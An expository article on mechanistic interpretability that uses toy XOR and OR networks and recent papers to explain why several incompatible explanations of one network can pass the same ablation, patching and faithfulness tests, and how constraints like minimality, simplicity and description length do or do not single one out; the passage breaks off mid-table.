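# Constraints Proposed to Single Out One Mechanistic Explanation of a Neural Network

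## How can several explanations of one network pass the same tests?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network produces its outputs. People choose the procedure for training a network, but they do not choose the method the network ends up using. Researchers therefore measure and alter the trained network's internal activity to try to identify the algorithm it runs. A mechanistic explanation is a claim about which algorithm a network runs for some behaviour and which parts of the network run it.

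Researchers test explanations of a network mostly by experiment, changing something inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Several explanations that contradict one another can pass the same tests with the same score. The candidate set is all the explanations that pass a given set of tests equally well. Researchers have proposed further requirements, here called constraints or tie-breakers, for choosing within this set. A constraint can be judged on its narrowing, which is how much it shrinks the candidate set, and on its truth-tracking, which is whether the candidate it favours is more likely to be the mechanism the network uses. A rule that always picked the explanation whose description came first in the alphabet would narrow the set to one candidate, but that candidate would be no more likely to be correct.

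### Looking inside a network

A network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers that training has set, and they stay the same from input to input. Its activations are the numbers it computes afresh for each input. A network small enough to work by hand shows both. It takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of the inputs is 1. It has two internal units, or neurons:

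P = max(0, a + b)

Q = max(0, a + b − 1)

output = P − 2Q, where anything above one half counts as "true"

The multipliers, such as the −2 in front of Q, are weights. On the input (1, 1), the activations are P = 2 and Q = 1, and the output is 0, which is the correct answer, "false". On (0, 1), they are P = 1 and Q = 0, and the answer is "true". Q is above zero only when both inputs are 1, like AND, and P is above zero when at least one input is 1, like OR. XOR means "OR but not AND", so one natural explanation is that the network computes OR in P and AND in Q, then combines them.

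One way to test this is ablation, which replaces a component's activity with zero, an average or some other fixed value. With Q held at zero, the network wrongly answers "true" on (1, 1), so Q matters there. But the result can depend on the replacement value. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected twelve neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%. Giving them the values they had on other questions changed almost nothing, because those values barely varied between questions. The model needed the neurons, but the test gave no evidence that they held information about a particular capital.

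Activation patching, a more selective test, replaces a component's activity with the activity the same component has on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the activity of one layer, and writes it into the same layer during the Colosseum run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that layer carries information about the landmark. In the XOR network, writing the value Q has on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) makes the output 1 − 2 = −1, which is "false". The network answers as though both inputs were 1, as the AND reading of Q predicts.

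The interesting claims about a large network concern groups of components. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a behaviour. In a language model, the components are usually attention heads, which move information between words, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which transform the information at each word. The usual test case is a sentence like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Researchers generate many such prompts by varying the names and places in a fixed sentence pattern, called a template. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the whole network's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated or patched. Minimality also requires that no part of an explanation can be removed without loss.

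Single neurons are often poor units of explanation, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in a network's activity that each stand for one thing. For example, a layer with only two neurons can represent "blue", "French" and "question" by giving each its own arrow in the plane, 120 degrees apart. The first neuron then reacts to all three, so its value alone doesn't show which is present, but each arrow still stands for one thing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to find such arrows. It rewrites the activity *h* as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the standard training objective as the average of ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁. Here *z* lists how strongly each feature is active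 and D(z) is the rebuilt activity, so the first term penalizes bad reconstruction and the second penalizes the use of many features. They also caution that finding a direction that makes a model refuse requests, or stop refusing, does not show that this direction is the only way the model represents refusal, or that it captures all of refusal. This caution applies well beyond SAEs.

### Starting from the circuit or starting from the algorithm

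Researchers can use these tools to reach an explanation in two ways. In the circuit-first route, they find a faithful circuit and then work out what its parts compute. They studied the "John and Mary" behaviour this way. The reading of P and Q above followed the same route, except that the network had only two neurons, so there was no need to search for a circuit.

In the algorithm-first approach, a researcher guesses the algorithm and then looks for it in the network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) introduces the idea with a network that computes x + y + z. A person might add x and y first, then add z. If the network does the same, some part of it should hold x + y. The researcher picks a likely location, swaps its activity between two inputs, and makes the same swap of x + y in the algorithm. If the network and the algorithm respond alike to all such matching interventions,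 the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The alignment map is the function that matches network activity to the algorithm's variables. A variable need not correspond to whole neurons. In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applies the method to the language model Alpaca, the variables sit in subspaces, which are combinations of directions that may involve many neurons.

Agreement is seldom perfect, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA):

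IIA = (matched swaps after which algorithm and network give the same output) ÷ (matched swaps tried)

In the XOR network, each of the four inputs can receive activity from any of the four, which gives 16 swaps for P and 16 for Q. The "OR but not AND" algorithm matches the network's answer on all 32, an IIA of 100%. Correct answers on ordinary inputs do not guarantee a perfect IIA. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that is correct on all four of its inputs but disagrees with the proposed algorithm on six of 32 swaps, an IIA of 81.25%.

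The algorithm-first approach is well suited to comparing rival explanations. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studies how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, adds three numbers from 1 to 10. It defines a separate algorithm for each order in which the model might add them and measures each algorithm's IIA at every layer.

### How the candidates multiply

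Adding two neurons to the XOR network lets several explanations pass the same tests. Let X = max(0, a − b) and Y = max(0, b − a), and let the output be P − 2Q + X + Y. The network still computes XOR. X and Y alone would be enough, since one of them is above zero exactly when the inputs differ, and so would P and Q alone. Of the 16 subsets of these four neurons, six give the right answer on every input when the rest are set to zero. Requiring minimality leaves two, which describe different algorithms: P and Q compute "OR but not AND", while X and Y compute "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". Both are perfectly faithful, but the network does both at once, so each explanation is wrong if taken as complete.

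This kind of redundancy also hides parts from tests that change one thing at a time. Setting any one of P, X and Y to zero changes no answer. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the general pattern as an OR gate. If either of two parts is enough, disabling only one doesn't change the output. Language models have such backups, including attention heads that take over when a researcher disables the head that normally does the task.

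Explanations can also differ in how they interpret a single neuron. To call a neuron a logic gate, one has to decide which activations count as "true". Suppose a neuron's activations on (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The neuron is an OR gate if the threshold for "true" is between 0.1 and 0.4, a copy of the first input if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and an AND gate if it is between 0.6 and 0.9. The rest of the circuit rules out some of these thresholds, because later gates have to work with the values earlier gates output, but often more than one remains.

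### Counting every explanation of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how many explanations of one network can pass the same tests. Borrowing a term from statistics, they call an explanatory task identifiable if its tests leave exactly one explanation, up to differences agreed not to matter. To check whether mechanistic interpretability meets that standard under its own tests, they trained small multi-layer perceptrons on Boolean functions such as XOR. They kept the networks tiny so that they could list and test every candidate explanation, whereas work on large models has to rely on a search that stops at the first good result.

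For the circuit-first route, they collected every circuit with zero circuit error, meaning it reproduces the behaviour perfectly. They then listed every way to read each circuit as a sequence of logic gates and kept the consistent readings, those in which the network's computations line up with the gates' throughout. For the algorithm-first route, they fixed the candidate algorithms, tried the possible alignment maps, and scored each pair of algorithm and map by IIA.

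One network trained on XOR had 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. That makes roughly 45,500 complete explanations of a network that computes a function with four possible inputs. The algorithm-first approach was stricter but also left more than one explanation. With only two candidate algorithms, it found 159 mappings that were both perfect and minimal, so at least one algorithm could be mapped onto the network in 80 or more ways.

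A single unlucky network would prove little, so Méloux and colleagues varied the size. The median number of explanations climbed steeply with the number of neurons per layer:

| Route | Median count, width 2 | Median count, width 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit-first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm-first | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The steep growth in the number of explanations with layer size is not surprising. Two layers of three neurons have 9 connections between them and therefore 512 possible subsets of connections, while two layers of five have 25 connections and more than 33 million subsets. XOR has only four inputs whatever the size of the network, so the number of tests that could rule out subsets stays the same.

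A network trained on one easy task may have several explanations because it has spare capacity. Real networks learn many things at once, so Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic functions together. In other runs, they added noise during training or changed the loss at which training stopped. All three changes affected the number of explanations, but none eliminated the problem. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on small Boolean networks, gives some support to the idea that spare capacity matters. As tasks became simpler, networks ended up with a single causal pathway and more redundant circuits. The paper also confirms that wider layers bring many more equivalent circuits.

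### Rivals and rewordings

Some explanations in such a count do not conflict with each other. If one researcher says that a neuron computes OR, with high activity meaning "true", and another says that it computes NOR (the opposite of OR), with high activity meaning "false", they are making the same claim in different notation. Calling P in the XOR network "OR" is also compatible with calling it "the sum of the inputs". OR is true exactly when that sum is above zero, so it is a coarser description. A count overstates the number of rival explanations unless it merges pairs like these.

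Explanations are incompatible when they cannot both be right about the network. They may attribute different algorithms to it, or they may place the same algorithm in different parts when each is meant to identify the parts that run it. Méloux and colleagues found both kinds of disagreement, since more than one algorithm could fit the same network and one algorithm could fit several of its subspaces. Explanations can also differ without conflicting. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers a formal criterion for such cases, under which two interpretations are equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent.

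In real language models, it is harder to tell rival explanations from variants of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, using common words in some runs and rare words in others. The circuits had different connections, but each also worked on the other kinds of words, and swapping activity between the conditions did not disturb the behaviour. The paper concludes that the circuits are variants of one mechanism. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, the alternative circuits were not interchangeable under the same kind of check. Whether a set of candidates contains rivals or variants seems to need testing case by case.

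### What tiny networks can and cannot show

The enumeration proves that the standard tests do not guarantee a unique explanation, but it does not show how many explanations would pass in a model people use. A language model has vastly more parts to combine, which should increase the number, but researchers can also test it on thousands of prompts rather than four inputs, which should reduce it. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in a somewhat more realistic network, trained on a standard collection of handwritten digit images called MNIST, but that network is still much simpler than a language model.

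Later work has looked at language models, which are too large for every candidate explanation to be listed. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete the "John and Mary" sentences, penalising the search for reusing connections it had already found. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, got every sentence right but shared only 96 connections. Chen, Jin and colleagues note that their circuits differ in kind from those of Méloux and colleagues, so this is a second finding of non-uniqueness rather than a larger-scale repeat of the first. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of twelve chosen neurons on questions that need two steps of reasoning. The full group could flip the model's answer in 28 cases across three models. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip it alone.

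There is also evidence that tests can leave only one explanation. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked a narrower question about the same kind of sentence. It looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer, so that swapping their activity swaps the output. It studied five models with the design of GPT-2 small that differ only in their seed, the random starting point of training. In each, exactly one pair out of all 144 heads passed. GPT-2 small itself needed three heads. So with coarse parts, a strict test and a demand for the smallest set, the candidate set can shrink to one. It is unclear how much of that uniqueness comes from the network and how much from the demand.

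### The proposed constraints

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation should have to be unique. People who only want to predict or steer a network may be content with any explanation that lets them do so, but those who want to understand it need a reason to prefer one candidate, which the existing tests do not provide.

Researchers have proposed eight kinds of reason to prefer one explanation over another. The oldest is simplicity, meaning the fewest parts or the shortest statement. Méloux and colleagues remark, though, that sparsity alone does not single out one explanation, and in the four-neuron XOR network more than one ties for sparsest. Another reason is agreement with the weights: an explanation should match the trained weights as well as the activity they produce on the test inputs. An explanation may also be preferred because it predicts the results of interventions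 that nobody used to find it, or because it works for several tasks and for prompts from other templates.

Stability means that a search returns the same answer when it is run again with another seed or another sample of data. Recurrence means that other networks trained on the same problem learn the same mechanism. The training history constraint is that the proposed parts formed when the behaviour appeared. The last constraint, readability for humans, often goes unstated, but researchers apply it whenever they restrict the search to algorithms that a person could write down. Searching only for lists of logic gates, for example, applies it from the start.

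## What can an extra constraint do in principle?

The eight proposed constraints look very different, but they can be compared using the notation of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). Its title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time falsely identified regions of its brain as predicting the emotions in the photographs. The paper discusses similar false alarms in AI, where a method finds an "explanation" in a network with random weights. It also discusses networks that several explanations fit equally well.

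### Explanations as answers to queries

The framework treats a network running on a chosen range of inputs as a causal system whose variables are its activations. A query is any well-defined question about that system, such as what the network outputs on an ordinary input, or what it would output if someone forced a particular neuron to 1. An explanation is a simpler model that gives its own answers to the same queries. To define an interpretability task, a researcher chooses three things:

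- μ, a distribution over queries, which sets how much each query counts
- E, the class of admissible explanations, such as all circuits or all lists of logic gates
- D, a measure of how far an explanation's answer is from the network's

The expected error of an explanation *e* is then

L(e) = average, over queries *q* drawn from μ, of D(the network's answer to *q*, the answer of *e* to *q*)

In this notation, a task is identifiable when exactly one explanation in E has the lowest expected error. If several tie, they form the candidate set.

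Familiar tests are special cases. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) equals 1 − L when μ is uniform over all matched swaps, E contains the possible alignment maps, and D is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. Circuit faithfulness uses fewer queries because it compares only ordinary outputs.

The choice of D matters because many different circuits can pass a check on the final answer alone. Suppose D checks only whether circuit and network give the same final answer, and 30 connections each add between 0 and 1 to the score of the right answer. These connections have over a billion subsets, but every subset's total lies between 0 and 30. If that range is divided into steps of one thousandth, at least one step must contain more than 35,000 subsets. If the right answer is ahead by more than a thousandth in one of those subsets, all of them give it. Chen and colleagues use this kind of near-equality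 between totals to prove that, under mild assumptions, several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour.

The size of the candidate set also depends on the network. Yavuz found that alternative groups of neurons were common when a language model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Training a network to be sparser does not reliably shrink the set. In the small Boolean networks studied in *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly correlated with unique circuits.

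### Two pathways to one output

The smallest example in *The Dead Salmons* has one input, X, which is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is A OR B. The possible circuits are {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty circuit. To run a circuit, a researcher sets every node outside it to 0.

Suppose the only query compares ordinary outputs. Then {A}, {B} and {A, B} all have zero error. With B set to 0, the output is A, which equals X, so {A} is always right, and {B} is always right for the same reason. {A, B} is always right because it is the whole network. The empty circuit always outputs 0 and is wrong whenever X is 1, so its error is *p*.

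Minimality rules out {A, B}, because either node can be removed without loss. That leaves {A} and {B}. Swapping the names of the two nodes would leave the network exactly the same, so any preference that ignores names must rank the two circuits equally.

A preference of this symmetric kind can sometimes select a unique explanation, contrary to the paper's stronger formal statement that none can. Swapping the names leaves {A, B} unchanged, so a preference for the largest faithful circuit is also symmetric, and it selects {A, B}. That choice is correct here, but the preference would be useless in general because it always returns the whole network.

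The table below adds two interventions. The notation do(A=1) means forcing A to 1 whatever the input. Each cell gives the output for X = 0 and then for X = 1.

| Query | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| do(A=1) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| do(B=1) | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Circuit {B} leaves A out, so it predicts that forcing A changes nothing, which is wrong when X is 0. Circuit {A} makes the same error about forcing B. If the three queries count equally and *p* is one half, {A} and {B} each have an error of 1/6, and {A, B} has none. The task is now identifiable, and its solution is {A, B}, the circuit that minimality had excluded. Forcing A to 1 gives it the value it has when X is 1, so this is an ordinary activation patch, which is why IIA can separate candidates that faithfulness cannot.

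Whether the circuit {A} should predict what happens when someone forces B depends on what a researcher claims about it. Faithfulness supports the true claim that A alone is enough to produce the behaviour, but the claim that the network produces the behaviour through A leaves out half the mechanism. To move from the first claim to the second, a researcher must assume that the chosen parts account for all the causal pathways. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, call this assumption circuit completeness and list it among several that papers seldom state. None of the ten papers they audited had a section on such assumptions, and five presented a score such as faithfulness as causal support without distinguishing the two. They chose the ten by hand, so the figures do not show how common the practice is. Joshi, Mueller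 and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that readers could take about half of them to claim more than the evidence supports.

### What more queries can do

The OR example illustrates a general result. Call an explanation exact if it answers every query on a list correctly. If the list is extended, any explanation that is exact on the longer list was already exact on the shorter one, so adding queries can remove exact explanations but never add any. Dropping queries therefore cannot make an unidentifiable task identifiable. Adding queries never removes a correct description of the network, because the network itself determines the right answers.

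The guarantee holds only if some explanation is exact, which is rare in large models. Suppose one explanation has an error of 0.1 on the only query and another has an error of 0.2, so the first is better. Adding a second query on which the errors are reversed creates a tie, because both explanations now have an average error of 0.15.

Some ties also cannot be broken by any query. If the example is changed so that the output is A, while B still copies X but nothing reads it, then {A} and {A, B} agree on every intervention, and only minimality can remove the idle node. So minimality correctly removes idle parts but wrongly removes redundant ones. Ordinary outputs do not show whether a part is idle or redundant, but forcing B to 1 does, because it changes the output of the OR network and not of this one.

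The interventions to try were obvious in the OR network. In a large network, a backup pathway may operate only in some contexts, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions will expose it. Each query also takes many runs to answer accurately, so adding queries requires more runs or makes the answers noisier.

### Evidence, restriction and preference

The framework suggests three ways a constraint can act. It can add evidence by putting new queries into μ, as when researchers test a circuit on interventions they did not use to find it. It can restrict E, as when researchers consider only lists of logic gates. Or it can leave both unchanged and express a prior preference for some explanations over others. A simplicity constraint can restrict E by limiting the size of explanations, or express a prior preference by penalizing size.

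A preference among explanations can be expressed as prior probabilities, which Bayes' rule multiplies by the probability each explanation gives to the data. Suppose a researcher who prefers small circuits gives {A} and {B} a prior probability of 45% each and {A, B} 10%. All three predict the ordinary outputs perfectly, so these probabilities stay the same even after a million ordinary inputs. One run of do(A=1) with X = 0 rules out {B} and raises {A, B} to 18%. A run of do(B=1) with X = 0 then rules out {A}, which makes {A, B} certain.

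So evidence can overturn a preference, but it cannot bring back an explanation that a restriction has excluded. If the researcher had allowed only one-node circuits, {A} and {B} would have stayed tied at an error of 1/6, and the only warning would have been that this error was not zero. *The Dead Salmons* therefore recommends reporting the remaining error and, when explanations tie, all of the tied explanations.

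The paper also distinguishes two sources of ties. Underspecification means the data do not constrain the explanation enough. It mainly affects methods that predict or reconstruct activity, such as SAEs, and the paper's main remedy is to restrict E. Overdetermination means the network contains several causes, each sufficient for the behaviour, as the OR network does. It mainly affects ablation, patching and circuit discovery, and the paper's main remedy is to use richer queries.

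Autoencoders can reconstruct the same activity equally well while storing different quantities. Suppose a layer records how much speech and how much music a sound clip contains. One autoencoder could store the two amounts, such as (3, 1), and another their sum and difference, (4, 2), whose entries stand for neither speech nor music. Requiring few active entries favours the first if clips often contain only one of the two sounds, because a clip with speech alone is (3, 0) in the first and (3, 3) in the second. But if speech and music always come in equal amounts, the same requirement favours the second, because (2, 2) becomes (4, 0).

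Problems and remedies therefore match only approximately. Here the restriction works if the data vary in the right way, and more varied data are a form of evidence. Joshi and colleagues count natural variation as a separate source of identifying information, alongside interventions and built-in assumptions. Their example is a type of autoencoder that provably recovers the concepts that vary in its data. If sentiment and topic always change together, it will not recover either one separately.

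### The explanatory virtues

Philosophers of science have long discussed how to choose between theories that fit the same facts. The fullest list of criteria for explanations of neural networks comes from Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*. They start from a case in which two teams studying the same algorithmic task produced explanations of the same model that looked valid but contradicted each other. To qualify, an explanation must be about the network itself, refer to real parts of it, give a step-by-step causal account, and be falsifiable. Among explanations that qualify, they prefer those with more explanatory virtues, which they define as properties that reliably indicate truth, as distinct from properties that researchers happen to value.

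| Virtue | What it requires | Reason or illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Gives high probability to the data in hand | Data that a theory makes likely count in its favour |
| Precision | Makes narrow predictions | Narrow predictions rule out more and are easier to refute |
| Co-explanation and unification | Connect observations that seemed separate | Electromagnetism joined electricity and magnetism |
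| Fruitfulness | Predicts data nobody had when proposing it | General relativity predicted the bending of starlight |
| Simplicity | Has few parts, a short statement or a short program | Conspiracy theories cover every fact by piling up additions |
| Being hard to vary | Gets worse with any small change | See the seasons, below |
| Lawfulness | Appeals to general principles | Laws simplify and unify many cases |

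Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the idea of a hard-to-vary explanation from the physicist David Deutsch. One Greek myth attributes winter to the goddess Demeter's sadness while her daughter is away, but the myth would make the same predictions with other gods. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis can't be changed so freely, and it correctly predicts opposite seasons in the two hemispheres.

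Several of the virtues have formulas. Co-explanation is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability an explanation gives to all the data together divided by the product of the probabilities it gives to each item alone. For example, two explanations might each give a probability of 1/2 to each of two yes-or-no results. If the first predicts that the results always match and the second treats them as independent, the first gives a matching pair a probability of 1/2 and the second gives it 1/4, so the first has one bit of co-explanation and the second has none. An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of log(accuracy) − complexity, meaning that no small edit increases this quantity.

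In the OR network, if each node adds one unit of complexity, {A} and {B} score −1 on ordinary outputs and {A, B} scores −2. Like minimality, the formula leaves {A} and {B} tied and wrongly excludes {A, B}. Once the data include do(A=1) and do(B=1), {A, B} scores highest because the one-node circuits assign probability zero to an observed output. The formula therefore picks the right circuit when the data leave little for the complexity penalty to decide.

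*The Dead Salmons* accepts the virtues as legitimate restrictions of E or preferences over it, but objects that they do not always leave one explanation. Méloux and colleagues question whether anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node than its rival. The virtues can also conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect accuracy to trade off against simplicity and recommend explanations in which neither can be improved without worsening the other. In most cases, a range of explanations meets this condition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary highest, but allow researchers to weigh the virtues according to their goals, so two researchers with the same evidence and list of virtues could choose different explanations.

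### Who needs a unique explanation?

A realist about mechanisms holds that a network runs some particular algorithm and that interpretability should find it. Two incompatible explanations cannot both describe that algorithm, so a realist needs evidence that singles one out. *The Dead Salmons* expresses sympathy for pragmatism but says that a realist's claims require identifiability. The OR network is compatible with realism because it has a definite mechanism, which uses both nodes, even though the ordinary test fails to pick it out.

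Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make the realist case at length in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They call the ideal account of a network's behaviour, in terms of its own learned structures, the "ur-explanation". In their stricter sense, an explanation is faithful if it matches the network's activity at every layer as well as its outputs. To argue that an ur-explanation exists, they adapt the argument from the philosophy of science that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were far from true. Likewise, if an explanation correctly predicts the activity at every layer and how that activity responds to interventions, the match is unlikely to be an accident.

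This is a good reason to think that a successful explanation describes something real, but weaker support for their further conclusion that the ur-explanation is unique. In the OR network, {A} predicts both A and the output perfectly on ordinary inputs, which is no miracle because B always has the same value as A. The argument gets stronger only as the interventions become more thorough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation for a person depends on that person's concepts, purposes and desired precision, so a realist can expect a unique explanation at most for a fixed level of detail.

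A pragmatist judges an explanation by what people can do with it, and need not choose between explanations that give the same answer to every question anyone will ask. Méloux and colleagues give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. {A} predicts the OR network's ordinary outputs as well as {A, B} does. But the choice matters to someone who wants to switch the behaviour off, because B still produces it when only A is disabled.

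Joshi and colleagues raise this objection against pragmatists who judge an interpretability method by its success on a test task. That success supports wider use only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail in use. They propose that the purpose should determine how unique an explanation must be. Recovering the features up to a linear remixing is enough for a classifier that sorts activity into two kinds. Steering a model towards a concept requires the right group of directions, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual features.

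### Two questions for each constraint

Whether a constraint narrows the set of candidate explanations is therefore a separate question from whether it favors the true one. In a tiny network, researchers can answer the first question by listing the candidates before and after applying the constraint. In a large network, they have to estimate the answer, for example by checking whether repeated searches still return different circuits.

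We can judge how well a constraint tracks the truth by comparing it with a random choice from the candidate set. In the OR network, when only ordinary outputs are available, a random choice among the three tied circuits is right one time in three, while minimality is never right. In the network with the idle copy, a random choice between {A} and {A, B} is right half the time, while minimality is always right. How often minimality is right overall depends on how often trained networks contain redundant parts and how often they contain idle ones, which can't be determined from a definition of simplicity.

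In the exact case, new queries never eliminate a correct explanation, but restrictions and preferences can. Restrictions and preferences reliably point to the correct explanation only if training tends to produce the kind of mechanism they favour. For example, a preference for short explanations is justified only with evidence that the mechanisms networks learn are short by the same measure.

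## Does choosing the simplest explanation settle the matter?

Simplicity is probably the constraint researchers use most, but they measure it in several ways. Circuit researchers may prefer the circuit with the fewest connections, or may require only that every part of a circuit be necessary. SAE researchers count how many features are active at once. The most general measure is description length, the number of bits needed to state an explanation and whatever it leaves unexplained.

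In the four-neuron XOR network, which explanation is simplest depends on the measure. One minimal circuit uses neurons P and Q ("OR but not AND"), and the other uses X and Y ("*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*"). Each has two neurons and six connections, so they tie on both circuit measures. Counting the non-zero numbers that a person would have to write down gives 7 for P and Q, because Q includes an extra −1, and 6 for X and Y. This count favours X and Y, although the network runs both pairs at once.

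### Circuits with no part to spare

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four meanings of "minimal" using a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts. Part v₁ copies x₂. Parts v₂ and v₃ both copy x₁, parts v₄ and v₅ both compute x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ is always false. The network outputs the XOR of all six, which is true when an odd number of them are true. The duplicates cancel, so the output always equals x₂.

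A circuit here is any subset of the parts, and it is faithful if the XOR of its parts equals x₂ on every input. Of the 64 subsets, 16 are faithful, and the four kinds of minimality rule out very different numbers of them.

| Requirement | Meaning | Faithful circuits left |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one part is indispensable | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks the circuit | 8 |
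| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks the circuit | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | 1 |

The five subset-minimal circuits are {v₁} and four pairs such as {v₂, v₄}. Requiring a circuit to have no unnecessary parts therefore leaves rivals that share no nodes. Requiring the fewest parts leaves only {v₁}. But like the one-node circuits in the OR network, {v₁} is a flawed account of the mechanism, because it implies that v₂ doesn't matter even though flipping v₂ flips the output.

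Finding the smallest circuit is a further problem. A common search starts with the whole network and tries to remove one part at a time, keeping each removal that leaves the circuit faithful. In the toy network, this search removes v₆ and then stops, because removing any other single part changes the output. This leaves five parts when one would be enough. Hadad and colleagues prove that the search reaches a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The toy network does not meet this condition, since {v₁} is faithful and {v₁, v₂} is not.

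A better search algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty altogether. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that, for multi-layer perceptrons, it is NP-complete to decide whether some circuit below a given size reproduces the network's output on a single input. No known algorithm solves every NP-complete problem quickly, and few computer scientists expect to find one. If the circuit has to work on all inputs, the problem is in a class that is probably harder still (Σ₂ᵖ), because each candidate must be checked on every input. Reliably finding a circuit close to the smallest size is also intractable. A quasi-minimal circuit for one input is easy to find, but as the toy example shows, requiring quasi-minimality may not exclude any candidates.

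These are worst-case results, and trained networks may be easier than the worst case. Brute force also works for small searches. The attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, which a researcher can test one by one, but about 770 trillion groups of ten, which are too many to test. For larger searches, a researcher usually has a small circuit but no proof that it is the smallest. Two teams with different small circuits can't use size to choose between them unless they know that nobody could find a smaller one.

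A circuit can also be small because its test was weak. Hadad and colleagues ran two searches for circuits in image classifiers. One checked faithfulness on sampled images, and the other used verification software to guarantee it for every small change to those images. For handwritten digits, circuits from the first search averaged 12.6 neurons and those from the second averaged 15.8. Only 19% of the circuits from the first search stayed faithful under all the small changes, so choosing the smaller circuit would usually have meant choosing one that fails on almost identical images.

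### Description length

Description length puts size and error on one scale, in bits. In its two-part form, the cost of an explanation *e* of some data D is

L(e) + L(D | e)

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to prefer the explanation e with the smallest total L(e) + L(D | e), where L(e) is the number of bits needed to state the explanation and L(D | e) is the number needed to correct its mistakes about the data D.

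Suppose explanation A takes 10 bits to state and gets 1% of inputs wrong, while explanation B takes 60 bits and is never wrong. With an efficient code, correcting A's errors takes about 0.08 bits per input on average. A's total is then about 18 bits on 100 inputs, which is less than B's 60, but about 91 bits on 1,000 inputs, which is more. The totals are equal at roughly 620 inputs. Researchers explaining a network can generate as many inputs as they like, so in this example their choice of how many to use determines which explanation has the lower total.

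The length of a statement also depends on the code. The theoretical ideal is Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs x. No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x, so researchers use practical codes that give an upper bound. Even the ideal depends on the programming language. If U and V are two general-purpose languages, then

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

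because anyone can turn a program in V into a program in U by putting an interpreter for V in front of it. The constant c is the length of that interpreter and doesn't depend on x. For a gigabyte of data, an interpreter of a few thousand bits makes no practical difference. A circuit explanation may take only a few dozen bits to state, and then the constant can be far larger than the gap between two rivals.

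The two explanations of XOR illustrate this. One language might have the gates AND, OR and NOT, and another only OR and BUT NOT, where "x BUT NOT y" is true when x is true and y is false. The second language has no AND gate, so "a AND b" becomes "a BUT NOT (a BUT NOT b)", which takes two gates.

| Explanation | Gates using AND, OR, NOT | Gates using OR, BUT NOT |
|---|---|---|
| (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b) | 4 | 4 |
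| (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a) | 5 | 3 |

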